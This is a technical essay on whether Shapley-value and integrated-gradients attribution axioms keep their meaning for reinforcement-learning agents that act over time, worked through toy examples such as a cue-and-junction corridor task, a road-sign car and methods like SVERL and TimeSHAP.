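# Do Shapley attribution axioms still mean anything when an agent decides over time?

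## Shapley values, their axioms and decisions made over time

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payoff among the players who produced it together. The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953. *Introduction to the Shapley value* (1988) recounts that he wanted to measure how much playing a game is worth. Machine-learning researchers have since applied the rule to models that turn many inputs into one output. They treat the inputs as players and the output as the payoff, and give each input a number for how much it contributed. This set of numbers is called an attribution. Much of its appeal is that the numbers add up exactly to the change in output they are meant to explain.

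That setting has one output and a fixed list of inputs. An agent that acts over time fits it less well. It may choose an action because of something it saw many steps ago or a plan it made earlier, and the action may change what it sees next. Shapley values can still be computed in such cases, but it is much less clear what they mean.

### The game, the formula and the axioms

A coalitional game consists of a set N of n players and a characteristic function v, which gives a payoff v(S) for every subset S of the players, called a coalition. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) give the example of a parliament with 100 members, where a vote passes with a simple majority. Parties A and B have 49 seats each, and party C has 2. Let v(S) be 1 if the parties in S can pass a vote and 0 if they cannot. Then v(S) is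 1 exactly when S contains at least two parties.

Shapley's rule lets the players join one at a time and credits each with the payoff it adds on arrival. Since that depends on who came earlier, the rule averages over all possible orders. In the parliament, whichever party arrives second turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Each party arrives second in two of the six orders, so each gets 1/3, and C with its 2 seats has as much voting power as A with 49. As a formula, the share of player i is

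$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|S|}}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The sum covers every coalition S that lacks player i, and the term in square brackets is what i adds to S. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the players in which exactly the members of S come before i. Exact computation requires evaluating 2ⁿ coalitions, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 inputs.

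The case for this rule over any other rests on four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares sum to v(all players) minus v(no players).
- Symmetry: two players who add the same to every coalition get the same share.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, each player's share in it is the same weighted sum of that player's shares in the two.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.

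Game theorists usually set v(no players) to zero. A model still produces some output when every informative input is missing, so attribution researchers subtract that output instead.

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets these requirements, though he stated them as three axioms. Sobolev's encyclopedia article, *Shapley value*, lists the three as symmetry, linearity and a stronger form of efficiency. The stronger form applies to any group T such that players outside T never affect a coalition's payoff, and it requires the members of T to divide exactly v(T) among themselves. Narahari (2012), in *The Shapley Value*, shows that this requirement contains two of the modern axioms. If T includes every player, it is ordinary efficiency, and any player outside such a T gets nothing.

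The proof breaks each game into "unanimity games", a method that is also useful later for reading particular attributions. For each group T, the unanimity game pays 1 to any coalition containing all of T and 0 to every other coalition. Players outside T are null and get zero. Players inside T are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency each gets 1 divided by the size of T. Every game that pays nothing to the empty coalition is a unique weighted sum of unanimity games, so linearity fixes all the shares. Shapley's original theorem covered only superadditive games, in which two separate coalitions never lose by merging. Dubey (1975) gave a proof for all games in *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value*. Attribution needs this wider version because an input can easily lower a model's output.

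The Shapley value needs the null-player axiom in addition to efficiency, linearity and symmetry. Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano (2026) point out in *Null Player Neutrality in TU-Games* that dividing the total equally, regardless of contribution, also satisfies those three. This contradicts Beechey and colleagues' remark that the null-player axiom follows from the others. The slip doesn't affect their formula, but without the axiom, a blank stretch of wall could get as much credit for an agent's turn as the sign it followed.

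### The same sum rule for gradients

A second family of attribution methods uses gradients, which measure how sharply an output responds to small changes in each input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced the best-known member, integrated gradients. The user picks a baseline input x′ to represent the absence of any signal, such as an all-black image. The method then moves in a straight line from x′ to the actual input x and accumulates the gradient of the output F along the way:

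$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Completeness means that the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues derive it from the fundamental theorem of calculus for any F that is differentiable almost everywhere. Sarpong and Commey treat efficiency and completeness as the same sum rule, with the baseline corresponding to "no players" and the actual input to "all players".

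According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions". This is true of the attributions' total, but much less so of how that total is divided among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where two complete methods disagree. The output is the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients credits the whole change of 1 to the first number, because that number is smaller all along the straight line from baseline to input. The Shapley calculation gives each number 1/2, because raising either one alone leaves the output at 0. They call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. The uniqueness theorem doesn't settle it either, since Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) note in *The Many Shapley Values for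 Model Explanation* that infinitely many methods satisfy all four axioms once inputs vary continuously.

### Agents that act over time

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, usually models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and pays a reward. A policy is the agent's rule for acting: it gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, usually with later ones discounted:

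$$G_t=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here R is the reward at a given step, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

An agent often sees only part of the state, which is called partial observability. Two situations that call for different actions can then look identical, so the agent has to rely on what it saw before. It carries information from step to step in its memory state, such as the internal numbers of a recurrent neural network or a note it has written to itself.

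Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each action contributed to later reward. For a chess program that wins on move 60, this includes working out whether move 20 helped. Researchers developed credit assignment mainly to train agents, and attribution mainly to explain models. The two overlap when someone wants to explain why an episode went as it did.

### A cue and a junction

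A small task shows where the difficulties come from. At step 1, an agent sees the cue "left" or "right". At steps 2 and 3, it sees a blank corridor. At step 4, it reaches a junction and turns in the direction the cue gave. The junction looks the same after either cue, so an agent that acted on the current frame alone would be right only half the time if the two cues were equally common. This agent remembers the cue and always turns correctly.

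Suppose the cue was "right". The payoff is the probability that the agent turns right at step 4, and the players are the cue frame, c, and the junction frame, j. To remove a player, put a blank corridor frame in its place. That gives four values:

- v(none) = 0. The agent sees nothing but corridor and walks on.
- v(c) = 0. The agent has its instruction and nowhere to turn.
- v(j) = 0.5. The agent has to turn, has no instruction, and guesses.
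- v(c,j) = 1.

There are two orders in which the frames can join.

| Order | Cue adds | Junction frame adds |
|---|---|---|
| Cue first | v(c) − v(none) = 0 | v(c,j) − v(c) = 1 |
| Junction frame first | v(c,j) − v(j) = 0.5 | v(j) − v(none) = 0.5 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.75 |

So the cue gets 0.25 and the junction frame gets 0.75, which sum to 1 as efficiency requires. Many people would have guessed the reverse, since the cue decided the direction. The split is easier to understand if we write the game as the average of two unanimity games. The first has value 1 whenever j is present, and the second has value 1 only when c and j are both present. The junction frame gets the 0.5 from the first game alone, because being at a junction gives the agent an even chance of turning right even without the cue. The 0.5 from the second game requires both frames, so they split it equally.

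The corridor frames at steps 2 and 3 could be players too. They are already blank, so replacing them with blank frames changes nothing. Both are therefore null players with a share of zero, and the other two shares stay the same. Counting the agent's memory as a player does change the result, as does allowing only the order in which the cue comes first.

Removing one frame at a time is a simpler test, but the effects do not sum to the payoff. Removing the cue lowers the probability by 0.5 and removing the junction frame lowers it by 1, a total of 1.5 for a payoff of 1. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025), a study of Shapley attribution for language models, gives a starker example in which two indispensable inputs each have a removal effect of 1, for a total of 2.

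Integrated gradients can reproduce the Shapley result here, but only with an extra assumption about how the network responds to partly visible frames. Suppose c and j rise from 0 to 1 as the cue and junction frames fade in from blank, and the probability of turning right is 0.5j + 0.5cj throughout. The integrals are then 0.25 for the cue and 0.75 for the junction frame. A second network could behave identically when frames are fully present or fully blank, but ignore the cue until it is about a tenth visible and then respond at full strength. The cue's share would fall to roughly 0.05 and the junction frame's would rise to 0.95. Both attributions are complete, but they differ because the networks respond differently to half-faded frames, which neither agent will ever encounter in the corridor.

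### Holding and informing

The sum rule always holds formally because it follows from algebra. For any order in which the players join, their contributions add up to v(all players) − v(no players), because each intermediate payoff appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so cancels. Averaging over orders leaves that total unchanged. The argument doesn't depend on the agent, the environment or what v means. In the corridor task, if v(none) = 0 and v(c,j) = 1 as before, but v(c) is set to 17 and v(j) to −4, which are impossible as probabilities, the cue gets 11 and the junction frame gets −10, which still sum to 1.

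The algebra does need v(S) to be one fixed number for each coalition. Naudot and colleagues show that this can fail for language models, which usually sample their outputs. Evaluating the same coalition twice can then give different payoffs, so the terms that should cancel leave a remainder. In the corridor, suppose the payoff were a single observed turn, 1 for right and 0 for left, instead of a probability. If the junction-only run came out as 0 when computing the cue's share and as 1 when computing the junction frame's, the shares would be 0.5 and 1, which sum to 1.5 instead of 1. Storing the first result for each coalition and reusing it makes the shares add up correctly, but the stored result may not be typical of the model. Using the true probability, where it is available, avoids both problems.

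The other axioms are also statements about v, and v may not measure what people care about. Sundararajan and Najmi construct a model that computes y² and never uses its other input, x. In their data, x = 5 occurs only with y = 5, and this combination is very rare. Their removal rule averages the model's output over the data points that match the known inputs. For the input (5, 5) the output is 25, against an average of about 2.5. Learning that x is 5 reveals that y is 5, so v(x alone) is also 25, and the two inputs share the difference between the output and the average equally, at 11.25 each. No axiom is broken, since x is not a null player in v. But anyone who reads the attribution as a guide to what the model uses will wrongly conclude that it uses x. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the axioms have "no natural interpretation" for this v. That seems slightly too strong, because 11.25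 is a defensible measure of how much x tells an outsider about the output, even though most users of an attribution want to know something else.

For decisions made over time, the sum of the Shapley values is informative only if the payoff is the quantity someone asked about, the players are distinct, and removing a player leaves a situation that could occur.

The choice of payoff depends on the question. "Why did the agent turn right?" may mean "why did it turn right and not left?", in which case the natural payoff is the probability of right minus the probability of left. In the game for turning left, the cue gets −0.25 and the junction frame gets 0.25. By linearity, subtracting these from the earlier shares gives 0.5 each. If the questioner takes the junction for granted, its frame stays in place throughout and is no longer a player. The difference in probability then rises from 0, when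 the agent guesses evenly, to 1, and the cue gets all of that increase. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with the product of two numbers at (1, 1). Against a baseline of (0, 0) the two inputs get half each, and against (1, 0) the second input gets everything. Each of these divisions correctly answers a different question. Beechey and colleagues complain that earlier Shapley explanations of reinforcement-learning agents often left it unclear whether they were dividing an agent's behaviour, the outcome of that behaviour or a prediction of the outcome.

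Two players are not distinct when they carry the same information. Suppose the cue frame shows both an arrow and the word "right", either of which is enough for the agent, and we treat them as separate players. The arrow and the word get about 0.083 each, and the junction frame gets 0.833. The cue's total falls from 0.25 to 0.167, although the agent sees and does the same things as before. It is easy to cause this problem by accident by listing a cue and the memory of that cue as separate players.

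The value v(j) = 0.5 assumes that the agent guesses evenly when the cue is removed. If every training episode contained a cue, the agent has never met this situation and its network might do anything. If it turns right with probability 0.9, the cue's share falls to 0.05, for a reason that has little to do with how the agent uses cues. Sundararajan and colleagues raised a similar worry about Shapley calculations in general, speculating that mixtures of input and baseline unlike anything in training could distort the attributions. Sequences add a further difficulty because earlier events help determine later ones. Suppose the agent had to read the cue to get through a door into the corridor. A coalition with the junction frame but without the cue would then place the agent at a junction it could never have reached, and the shares would still sum to 1.

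## Explaining one decision from the current observation

Shapley attribution is most likely to work for an agent when it explains one decision and the agent relies only on its current observation. The players are then parts of that observation, such as the squares of a game board, and no earlier event has to be removed. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of steps or a single action. Per-frame attribution explains a single action by dividing its probability, or some other payoff, among the parts of the observation present when the agent acted.

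The most careful version is Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning (SVERL). Beechey, Smith and Şimşek introduced it in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) and extended it in a 2025 paper. Earlier researchers had mostly run SHAP, a software package for approximating Shapley values, directly on an agent's policy or value function.

### The policy game

In SVERL's policy game the payoff is π(s,a), the probability that policy π picks action a in state s. The players are the features of that state. A trained policy expects all of its features, so it has no output for a state with some of them missing. Beechey and colleagues fill the gap by averaging over the states that the agent visits. If C is the set of known features, then

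$$v(C)=\sum_{s'}p^{\pi}(s'\mid s_C)\,\pi(s',a)$$

Here s_C is the values of the known features, and p^π(s′ | s_C) is the fraction of time the agent spends in state s′, counting only states that match those values. When every feature is known, v equals π(s,a), and when none is known, v is the average probability of action a over all the states the agent visits. Of all the policies that use only the features in C, v is closest to the original policy in squared error. It also averages only over states the agent reaches, which avoids the impossible combinations of feature values that other removal rules can produce.

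The axioms still apply when the payoff is the probability of action a. Efficiency makes the shares sum to π(s,a), the probability of a in the current state s, minus the average probability of a over the visited states. Symmetry and the null-player axiom now concern how much each feature changes the probability of a. By linearity, if an agent follows policy π with probability α at each step and policy ω otherwise, a feature's share is the same weighted average of its shares under π and ω.

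The last claim, that shares mix in this way, holds when we mix the two games, but it can fail when an agent alternates between two policies. That agent visits different states from an agent that follows either policy alone, so the averages in its own game can differ from the mixture.

Beechey and colleagues' running example is a self-driving car that reads road signs. Each sign shows a direction and the distance to the destination. At the first junction, the sign points right and gives 10 miles, and the car turns right. They imagine two agents that could be driving. Agent A follows the arrow and ignores the distance. Agent B turns right if it sees either the right arrow or the 10 miles. Each agent guesses when it can see none of the information it uses.

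| What the agent can see | Agent A: probability of right | Agent B: probability of right |
|---|---|---|
| Direction and distance | 1 | 1 |
| Direction only | 1 | 1 |
| Distance only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Share of direction** | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **Share of distance** | 0 | 0.25 |

The two agents act identically at every intact sign, but the shares differ because A could no longer choose the right way if someone painted over the arrow, while B still could. A person watching the car could not have learned this. Shapley values would be well worth computing if they reliably revealed such differences.

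However, the table assumes we know how each agent handles a damaged sign, and SVERL's averaging rule doesn't have that information. On its route the car passes two signs, "right, 10 miles" and then "left, 2 miles". Only the first reads 10 miles, and the car turns right there, so v(distance) is 1 and each feature gets 0.25. The calculation uses only what the car does at intact signs, so it gives agents A and B the same shares and credits A's turn partly to a number that A ignores. Beechey and colleagues note that their rule matches agent B here, and they defend the equal split because either feature is enough to identify the action. As with the y² model in the previous section, the shares describe what an observer could infer. Drawing the missing features independently would distinguish the two agents, but it would require querying the policy on signs the car never meets, such as "right, 2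 miles".

The averaging rule is more informative when features differ in how much they reveal. In another of their examples, an agent circles clockwise through four squares, each with a number and a colour. Squares 3 and 4 are both green, and the agent goes north from square 3 and west from square 4. At square 3, the number contributes 0.625 to the probability of going north and the colour contributes 0.125. For going west, the number contributes −0.375 and the colour 0.125. The colour therefore raises the probability of both moves equally, and only the number distinguishes them.

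Exact calculation is feasible for somewhat larger problems. Beechey and colleagues trained an agent on a 4 × 4 version of Minesweeper with two hidden mines and about 175,000 states. In the position they examine, several uncovered numbers help locate one mine, but a single square holds the only clue that fixes the other's position. That square gets the largest share of the attribution for both the agent's choice and its expected return. An observer would find it hard to pick out that square by watching the agent play.

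In all these examples, the current state contains everything the policy uses, which isn't true for many agents. In Mastermind, a code-guessing game that they also analyse, the board still displays the earlier guesses and the feedback on them, so a feature of the current state can carry information from two moves ago. The corridor agent from the previous section has no such record in its current observation. If we blank out the junction frame but leave the agent's memory unchanged, the frame gets the whole payoff and the cue gets nothing.

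### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

SVERL has three versions, each of which divides a different payoff. The behaviour version divides the probability of an action. The outcome version divides the agent's expected return, taking into account that the agent may act differently with less information. The prediction version divides an estimate of the return, made by the agent or an observer, while the agent still sees everything.

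The road-sign car shows how far apart these can be. It loses 1 point for each turn and gains 10 on arrival, so its return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Under the averaging rule, direction and distance always receive equal shares on this route:

| Payoff | Each feature's share at the first junction | Each feature's share at the second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of the turn taken | 0.25 | 0.25 |
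| Outcome: expected return | 0 | 2.5 |
| Prediction: estimated return | −0.25 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the left and right routes to the destination are equally long. The sign determines the turn but has no effect on the return, so its outcome shares are zero. At the second junction, a wrong turn takes the car off the map with a return of −1. A car that guesses there can expect 4, so the sign is worth 9 − 4 = 5. For the prediction shares, an observer who knows only that the car is somewhere on its route estimates a return of 8.5, and reading the first sign lowers the estimate to 8 because the destination is still far away. The first sign's contribution is therefore positive for the turn, zero for the outcome and negative for the prediction, and all three are correct measures of how much it mattered.

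The outcome version also needs a rule for where to hide features. SVERL hides them every time the agent is in the state being explained, and in no other state. Both parts of this rule affect the attributions, as a small grid from the 2025 paper shows. From square 1, the agent must go east to square 2 and then north three times to reach the goal. Each move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal adds 10, so the return from square 1 is 6. Trying to go north from square 1 uses a move but leaves the agent in place. The players are the agent's x and y coordinates.

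With both coordinates hidden, the averaged policy goes east from square 1 with probability 1/7, because the agent spends most of its time going north elsewhere. Each failed attempt returns it to the same square with its coordinates still hidden. It needs seven attempts on average, so its expected return is 10 − 7 − 3 = 0. Knowing only y raises the probability of going east to 1/3 and the expected return to 4, and knowing x is enough for the full 6. The shares are therefore 4 for x and 2 for y.

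Suppose instead that we hid the coordinates only on the first attempt. An agent that went the wrong way would lose one point and then recover. The four returns become about 5.14 with neither coordinate, 5.33 with y, and 6 with x or with both. The shares fall to about 0.76 for x and 0.10 for y, so x now gets about eight times as much as y instead of twice as much. SVERL's outcome game measures how much return the agent loses when features are hidden every time it visits one state. Someone who asks about a decision made at a particular moment is more likely to want the effect of hiding them once. The 2023 paper also has a variant that hides the features in every state, which suits questions such as whether road markings matter to a car's driving in general.

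### Why a value function does not explain performance

A value function gives the return that an agent can expect from each state. Researchers have attributed it to features to find out which ones help an agent do well, but Beechey and colleagues show that this fails in both directions.

In their first example, the best move is always north. The expected return is 8 from either square in the lower row and 9 from either square in the upper row. In the lower-left square, an observer with no information estimates 8.5, and learning the row lowers this to 8, whether or not the observer already knows the column. The row's share is therefore −0.5. The agent goes north and gets a return of 8 from that square whether or not it sees the row, so seeing the row does it no harm, although the negative share suggests otherwise.

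The opposite error occurs in noughts and crosses. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its value function is zero everywhere and every feature's share of it is zero. But in the example position, the agent will lose unless it blocks a line immediately, and it needs to see the opponent's two marks to detect the threat. SVERL's outcome version gives those two marks the largest shares.

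Both errors arise because a value function describes the original agent, with all its information intact. Hiding a feature from the value function changes the forecast, but the agent still sees the feature, so its behaviour stays the same. The axioms hold in both cases, and the shares correctly explain the forecast.

### Adding the shares over an episode

Shares computed at each step can be added up as long as the same players are present throughout, as "direction" and "distance" are on the car's route. Adding the games for the separate steps gives one larger game, and by linearity, a player's share in that game is the sum of its shares at each step.

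*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) applies this principle to 1,671,587 users of the social network Bluesky. The users are the players, and the payoff is an indicator of activity around a topic, measured on each of 14 days. The method is integrated gradients with users in place of pixels. According to an appendix, "each axiom holds at every fixed t" and adding over users or over days preserves the axioms. The algebra is correct, but efficiency then makes the users' totals sum to the indicator's height above its baseline, added up over all 14 days. If a topic stays one unit above the baseline for all 14 days, the method divides 14 units among the users, even though the indicator did not change after the first day.

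Efficiency makes the daily totals even less informative, because each day's shares must sum to that day's indicator minus a constant. A plot of the totals is therefore the original curve shifted up or down, though the paper presents them as showing when a phenomenon turned. The division among users does add information, but it can miss one user's influence on others. If one user's post on Monday draws thousands of others into a conversation on Tuesday, Tuesday's shares go to those thousands. The paper does say that its shares are not claims about what would have happened without a given user.

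The road-sign car has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Adding its behaviour shares for the two turns it took gives 0.5 for direction and 0.5 for distance. The total of 1 is the combined amount by which the two turns were more probable than average. It is neither the return, which was 8, nor the probability of driving that route, because the probabilities of successive turns multiply. Using the logarithm of each probability as the payoff would solve the multiplication problem, since the logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability. But the total would still measure what the agent did, not what it earned, and it would hold the recorded route fixed. Without the first sign, the car might have turned left and never reached the second junction, but the sum still includes that junction.

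If we follow one fixed action instead of the action taken at each step, a feature's shares can sum to zero. For turning right, direction gets 0.25 at the first junction and −0.25 at the second. Beechey and colleagues prove that every feature's behaviour shares for a given action average to zero over the states the agent visits. This follows from the removal rule. Averaging v(C) over the visited states gives the overall probability of the action, whichever features are in C, so on average no feature adds anything. Beechey and colleagues attribute the result to efficiency, but efficiency alone implies only that the features' combined share averages to zero.

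Outcome shares do not cancel in this way, but adding them across steps counts the same rewards repeatedly. The return from square 1 includes everything the agent later earns from square 2. In the grid with the blind spot, the shares sum to 6 at square 1 and about 0.17 at square 2, which together exceed the episode's return of 6. Dividing the return only once, among the actions that produced it, requires a different game.

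### Equal shares, different behaviour

People usually want an attribution to help them predict behavior, such as whether the agent would still brake if the car ahead were a little closer. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that for some such questions, attributions that add up exactly can be no better than guessing.

Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is the sum rule from before, except that the baseline may be a distribution of inputs, in which case the attributions sum to f(x) minus the average output over that distribution. Linearity concerns additive models, whose output is a sum of functions that each take one feature. In such a model, a feature must get the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both conditions.

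The user has to tell which of two behaviours a model shows near the input x when one feature changes slightly, for instance whether the output rises or falls. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a statistical test. For each behaviour, they score a decision rule by its lowest probability of being right across the models that show that behaviour. A user who ignores the attribution and guesses "falls" with probability h is right with probability h for falling models and 1 − h for rising ones, so the two scores sum to 1. The theorem implies that no rule based only on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a higher sum.

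An attribution that satisfies completeness may not show how an agent would respond to a small change in its input. Suppose a braking agent's only input is the distance to the car ahead. It brakes with probability 0.1 at a baseline distance of 100 metres and 0.6 at the actual distance of 20 metres, so completeness forces the attribution to be 0.5. One agent with these two values might become steadily more likely to brake as the distance shrinks. Another might reach 0.7 at 25 metres and then brake less as it gets closer, because it begins to swerve instead. At 19 metres the first agent's probability is above 0.6 and the second's is below it. Anyone who sees only the 0.5 must make the same prediction for both agents, and will be wrong about one of them. Linearity extends the argument to agents with many inputs, because in an additive model each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's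 own function. Whatever the function does near the actual input x, it can be chosen far from x to keep the attribution the same.

The theorem makes two assumptions. The feature must vary continuously around x, and the baseline must place some weight outside the small range in question. The model class must also be able to combine the local behaviour in question with many different piecewise-linear continuations elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption, but linear models, which most attribution methods describe correctly, do not. The theorem covers the worst case, so a user who knows more about a particular model may do better. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, in theory for a distribution of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets.

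The theorem applies directly to SVERL's averaging rule only when features are independent. When features are correlated, the rule can credit a feature that the model ignores, which violates linearity in Bilodeau and colleagues' sense. But the road-sign agents already show the failure described by the theorem in a simpler way, because they have identical shares under the averaging rule and behave differently when the arrow is missing.

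A separate result in *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attributions to individual features fail even for very simple functions with just one group of correlated features. The paper proposes attributing to groups instead. For the car, that would mean treating the whole sign as one player. The sign would then get 0.5 for both agents, which is correct for both, but we could no longer ask which part of the sign an agent had read.

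### What attributions can still answer

A defender of attribution can reply that the theorem limits which questions attributions can answer but doesn't change their stated meaning. The braking agent's 0.5 is still the difference between its behaviour at 20 metres and at 100 metres. Beechey and colleagues similarly say of their own method that Shapley values measure contributions to a chosen payoff and do not reveal causal mechanisms, so any further explanation of the agent is a hypothesis that needs testing.

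I think this reply is correct as far as it goes, but it gives up much of what makes attributions attractive.

Readers usually infer more from an attribution than it states. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trial study in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to show that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem implies that this inference is invalid in general, because a model can be highly sensitive to a feature whose attribution is zero.

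Testing a hypothesis with more attributions can also mislead. In Minesweeper, Beechey and colleagues found negative outcome shares for unopened squares that hid mines. They suggested that seeing such a square unopened lowers the expected return because it makes the agent more likely to open it. To check, they computed each unopened square's share in the probability that the agent opens that same square, and took the positive shares they found as support. But the agent can only open unopened squares, so under the averaging rule, learning that a square is unopened can never lower the probability of opening it, and the shares could not have been negative. A better test would be to bar the agent from opening the square and see whether the negative outcome share disappears.

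Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding what one wants to know, then querying the model repeatedly to find out. For the braking agent, this means trying 19 metres and 21 metres. When a policy depends only on the current observation, such queries take little compute, and one can interpret the answers without axioms.

### Testing explanations of Atari agents

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined saliency maps, which colour the parts of a screen according to how strongly they affect a network's output. The values in these maps need not add up to any particular total, but people read them much as they read attributions. Among 90 papers, Atrey and colleagues found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about game-playing agents. Those 11 papers made 46 claims, of which only three had further experimental support.

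Atrey and colleagues tested a popular claim that agents playing Breakout learn to aim at tunnels. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and agents often open a tunnel through the wall of bricks and send the ball behind it. Saliency maps lit up around the tunnel, which seemed to confirm the claim. If the claim is right, the bright region should follow the tunnel when it moves. The researchers used a version of the game that let them edit the positions of objects directly, so every altered screen was a proper Breakout screen and not a blurred or masked one. They mirrored the bricks in one test, and the bricks, ball and paddle together in another. The bright region did not follow the tunnel in either test.

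This result is stronger evidence against the explanation than against the map. The network may well have responded to those pixels in the original frame, as the map indicated, without having a general concept of a tunnel. An attribution with an exact sum would not have helped, because it too would have described only that frame. The experiment used small networks and a training method from 2016, so it is not evidence about how current agents represent tunnels. But its method of changing the game and checking whether the explanation still holds can be applied to any agent whose environment can be edited. The method does not seem to have become routine. Saulières, whose selection of papers ends in 2024, repeats an earlier review's finding that counterfactual explanations are under-represented in the field.

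*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) applies Shapley values for single states to larger inputs. It compresses the screens of the Atari games MsPacman and RoadRunner into 16 numerical features and computes Shapley values for the states that a trained agent visits. It also fits simpler models, such as decision trees, to imitate the agent's actions. The input is a stack of four frames, so the "current observation" includes a little of the past, and a feature's Shapley value cannot show which frame mattered. One of the MsPacman agents took the same action at every step, and its Shapley values were negligible. Under SVERL's averaging rule, the null-player axiom would make them exactly zero, because the probability of that action is 1 whichever features are hidden.

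Their results also show that a model can match most of an agent's decisions and still get a very different return over whole episodes, because a few different choices can change every state that follows. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, they compared two simple imitations of the same agent. A decision tree chose the agent's action in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of the agent's return. A logistic regression did so in 73.0% of states and earned 198.4%.

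## Counting memory and earlier observations

The corridor agent turns right because of a cue it saw three steps earlier, so an attribution limited to its current observation leaves out the reason for the turn. To include it, we have to decide whether the players in the game are the earlier observations, the memory state they left behind, or both. The shares depend heavily on this choice, and the axioms provide no basis for making it.

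### Three ways to treat the memory state

*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways to explain a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one event at a time and updates a memory state.

The simplest approach is to freeze the memory state and change only the current input. In the corridor example, this gives the junction frame the whole payoff. The cue gets nothing, however much the agent relied on it, because it is not a player.

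In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) made saliency maps by blurring one patch of the current frame, leaving all earlier frames unchanged, and measuring how much the agent's action scores changed. In Pong, as the ball approached, the agent seemed to rely on its own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. They concluded that it had learned a precise series of moves that beats one predictable opponent. That may be right, but this agent had a memory. Blurring the ball in one frame does not erase the ball's earlier path from its memory, so an agent that tracked the ball well could produce the same map.

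Alternatively, the memory state can be treated as one player and the current input as another. Blanking the memory at the junction leaves the agent guessing, so the memory gets 0.25 and the junction frame gets 0.75. The 0.25 covers everything in the memory, including any plan the agent made earlier, and is not linked to a particular event.

Bento and colleagues chose to change the whole input sequence and recompute the network's memory from the changed inputs. The players are then the four frames, and the cue again gets a share of 0.25 and the junction frame 0.75.

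### When the cue and the memory of it are both players

An explanation that mentions both what the agent saw and what it remembered needs three players: the cue, the memory state and the junction frame. It also needs a rule for what happens when the cue is present without the memory, or the memory without the cue, and at least three such rules are defensible.

- Either one can supply the direction. This fits an agent that keeps a written note of the cue and can also look back at the cue frame. The shares are the same as when the cue frame showed both an arrow and a word: 1/12 each for the cue and the memory, and 5/6 for the junction frame.
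- Removing the memory blanks it for good. Whatever the cue wrote there is gone by the time the agent reaches the junction. If the memory is present, it holds "right" with or without the cue frame. The cue adds nothing to any coalition, which makes it a null player, and the memory gets 0.25.
- The memory is only a place to write things down. Without the cue it stays empty, and without the memory the agent forgets the cue. The agent needs both to know the direction, so each gets 1/6.

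| Players and removal rule | Cue | Memory | Junction frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current frame only, memory frozen | not a player | not a player | 1 |
| Memory state and current frame | not a player | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| All frames, memory recomputed | 1/4 | not a player | 3/4 |
| Cue and memory, either is enough | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/6 |
| Cue and memory, memory blanked for good | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Cue and memory, both needed | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

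Every row sums to 1, so efficiency gives no reason to prefer one row over another. The combined credit for knowing the direction ranges from 0 to 1/3, even though the agent saw, remembered and did the same things in every row.

When either the cue or the memory is enough, their combined share is smaller than the share the cue got by itself, because each makes the other less necessary. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) isolates the effect in a game where either of two identical players earns the full payoff of 1 alone and adds nothing when the other is present, so each gets 1/2. A player can therefore get a positive share even if the others could replace everything it contributes.

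Dividing one player into several parts can also raise its credit. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with two data providers who are both essential and get 1/2 each. If one provider registers under two names and splits its data so that both halves are essential, each of the three names gets 1/3, and that provider gets 2/3 in total.

The frame rate of an agent's camera can have the same effect without any cheating. Suppose the camera records the cue as three frames instead of one. If any one frame is enough to read the cue, the cue's total share falls from 0.25 to 0.125. If the agent needs all three, the share rises to 0.375.

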